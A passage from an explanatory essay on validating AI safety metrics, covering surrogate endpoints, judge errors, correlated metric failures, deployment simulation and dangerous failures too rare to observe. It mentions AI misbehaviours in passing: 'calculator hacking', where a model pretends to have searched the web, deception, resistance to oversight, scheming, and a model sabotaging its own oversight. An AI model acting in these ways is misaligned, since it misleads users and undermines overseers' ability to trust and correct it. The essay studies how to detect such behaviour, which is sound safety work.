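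According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers assigned 755 to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). For deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, the ratio was 3.6 (1.7 to 7.9). A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early with higher mortality. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

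In the notation used for sweeps, T was negative and B was positive and larger in magnitude. A bigger study of extra heartbeats would have given even stronger evidence that the drugs suppressed them, but only a trial that counted deaths could reveal the harm.

Ross Prentice defined a good surrogate as one for which a test on the surrogate is also a valid test on the true outcome. Researchers can check a condition that comes with this definition, which is that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value should have the same outcomes. The surrogate would then capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. If a drug suppresses extra heartbeats but can also trigger a fatal rhythm, treated patients will die more often than untreated patients with equally few extra beats, and the surrogate fails the condition.

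The same check works on a judge. In the earlier example, the judge passed 73 of every 100 answers before the intervention, of which 3 (4%) were harmful. After the intervention, which only softened the model's tone, it passed 82, of which 12 (15%) were harmful. Experts who read a few hundred passed answers from each version would probably notice the difference.

Useful metrics can also fail Prentice's condition, though, if it is applied strictly. After the intervention that really reduced harmful answers from 30 to 20, 2 of the 82 answers that the judge passed were harmful, or 2%. This differs from the original 4%, so the judge fails the condition here too, although it underestimated the gain by only one point. It is also hard to show that a metric meets the condition, because a small study that finds no difference may have missed one.

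A less strict approach measures, across many treatments, how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. A safety team could audit 50 interventions and compare their real gains with their benchmark gains. But the result applies only to similar interventions. A drug with a new mechanism, or an intervention that raises the score in a new way, may not fit the pattern. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors made a similar mistake with evidence of harm, by extending the trial's warning to kinds of heart disease it did not include.

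### Several metrics with different flaws

Adding metrics helps much less if their errors are correlated. Suppose each of three metrics wrongly passes 20% of useless interventions. If the errors are independent, only 0.8% of useless interventions will pass all three. Now suppose half of each metric's errors come from a weakness all three share, such as relying on judges that overrate a confident tone. At least 10% of useless interventions will then pass all three, and adding more metrics with the same weakness would hardly lower this figure.

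The errors are independent enough if, among interventions with the same real effect on safety, a large error on one metric does not predict a large error on another. Metrics are more likely to meet this condition if they work in different ways, for example one using a judge and another running a program to check whether an attack succeeded. The search should also leave out at least one metric, because agents that optimise all of them will look for interventions that score too well on all of them.

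Agreement between metrics does not show that the condition holds. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), researchers at OpenAI had models answer real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and ranked the models by how often a judge found a problem. For the 11 models that also had Petri audit results, this ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the Petri ranking. Petri targets serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. The researchers suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency towards safety that extends to serious cases. A more cautious explanation is that common failures such as hallucination drive both scores, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

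Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such shared errors will be a particular problem for research done by AI agents. They imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. Together the papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but they could all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave. Someone who treated them as independent would then be too confident, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

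They describe three sources of shared error. Copies of an agent have the same weights and training, human reviewers have similar biases, and research projects reuse the same methods and assumptions. Shared weights and training make this problem worse in automated research than in human research, and agents can produce so much evidence that the connections are harder to trace.

Checking metrics or papers in pairs may not be enough either, because Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can have related errors even when no two members do. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match are three facts, any two of which are independent but together determine the third. An agent could simplify the problem by picking out the few most important papers, but the conclusion would then depend on that agent's judgement. A random audit of the final discoveries avoids this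 difficulty because nobody needs to know how the errors are related.

### Replaying real conversations

All these methods work better if the trusted data closely resemble actual use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to produce such data before a model's release, called deployment simulation. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and have the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count how often the replies contain each of about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check how well the simulation predicted the actual rates.

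*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, an evaluation built from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about as well as guessing.

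The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, although it did better for most categories that changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so better engineering may fix much of the problem.

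Models were also less likely to recognise the simulation as a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both the simulated and the real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation. This should greatly reduce the part of the divergence caused by evaluation awareness.

The simulation does not remove the part of the divergence that comes from the grader. The researchers validated their predictions with the same graders before and after release, so a misbehaviour that the graders always miss would be absent from both figures. The simulation predicts what the graders will find in deployment, but a team still needs expert labels to learn how often the graders are right.

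The method also requires many replies when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an intervention halves a misbehaviour rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000 replies. To make this difference three times its standard error, a team would need about 270,000 replies from each version of the model, or more than 70 million for all 270 discoveries. Deployment simulation is therefore better suited to auditing a few final candidates than to scoring a whole sweep.

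Most researchers have no access to private conversations, but public ones can partly replace them. In the OpenAI study, predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains few conversations of that kind.

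### Properties too rare or dangerous to observe

Deployment simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to produce failures and correct for the uneven sampling, but they would need to know roughly which conversations those are. This oversampling would not help with a failure that depends on new abilities or tools that never appear in old conversations.

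Other failures, such as a model sabotaging its own oversight, are too dangerous to wait for. Without observed cases, a team has no outcomes to audit, no true labels for correcting a judge, no calibration cases for conformal selection, and no way to check a surrogate. The team can still assume a margin or add more metrics, but it cannot test whether the margin is large enough or whether the metrics' errors are independent. Negative controls remain possible, but they provide little evidence about the interventions with the highest scores.

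Researchers can sometimes create a substitute by training a small model to have the dangerous tendency, then checking which interventions remove it. They know the model has the tendency because they put it there. But a planted tendency may respond differently to those interventions than one that emerged by itself in a more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues observe that current methods can be tested reliably only on models weaker than humans, and that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Applying the results to stronger models again assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, and here a team could not safely collect a random sample of the new cases to check that assumption.
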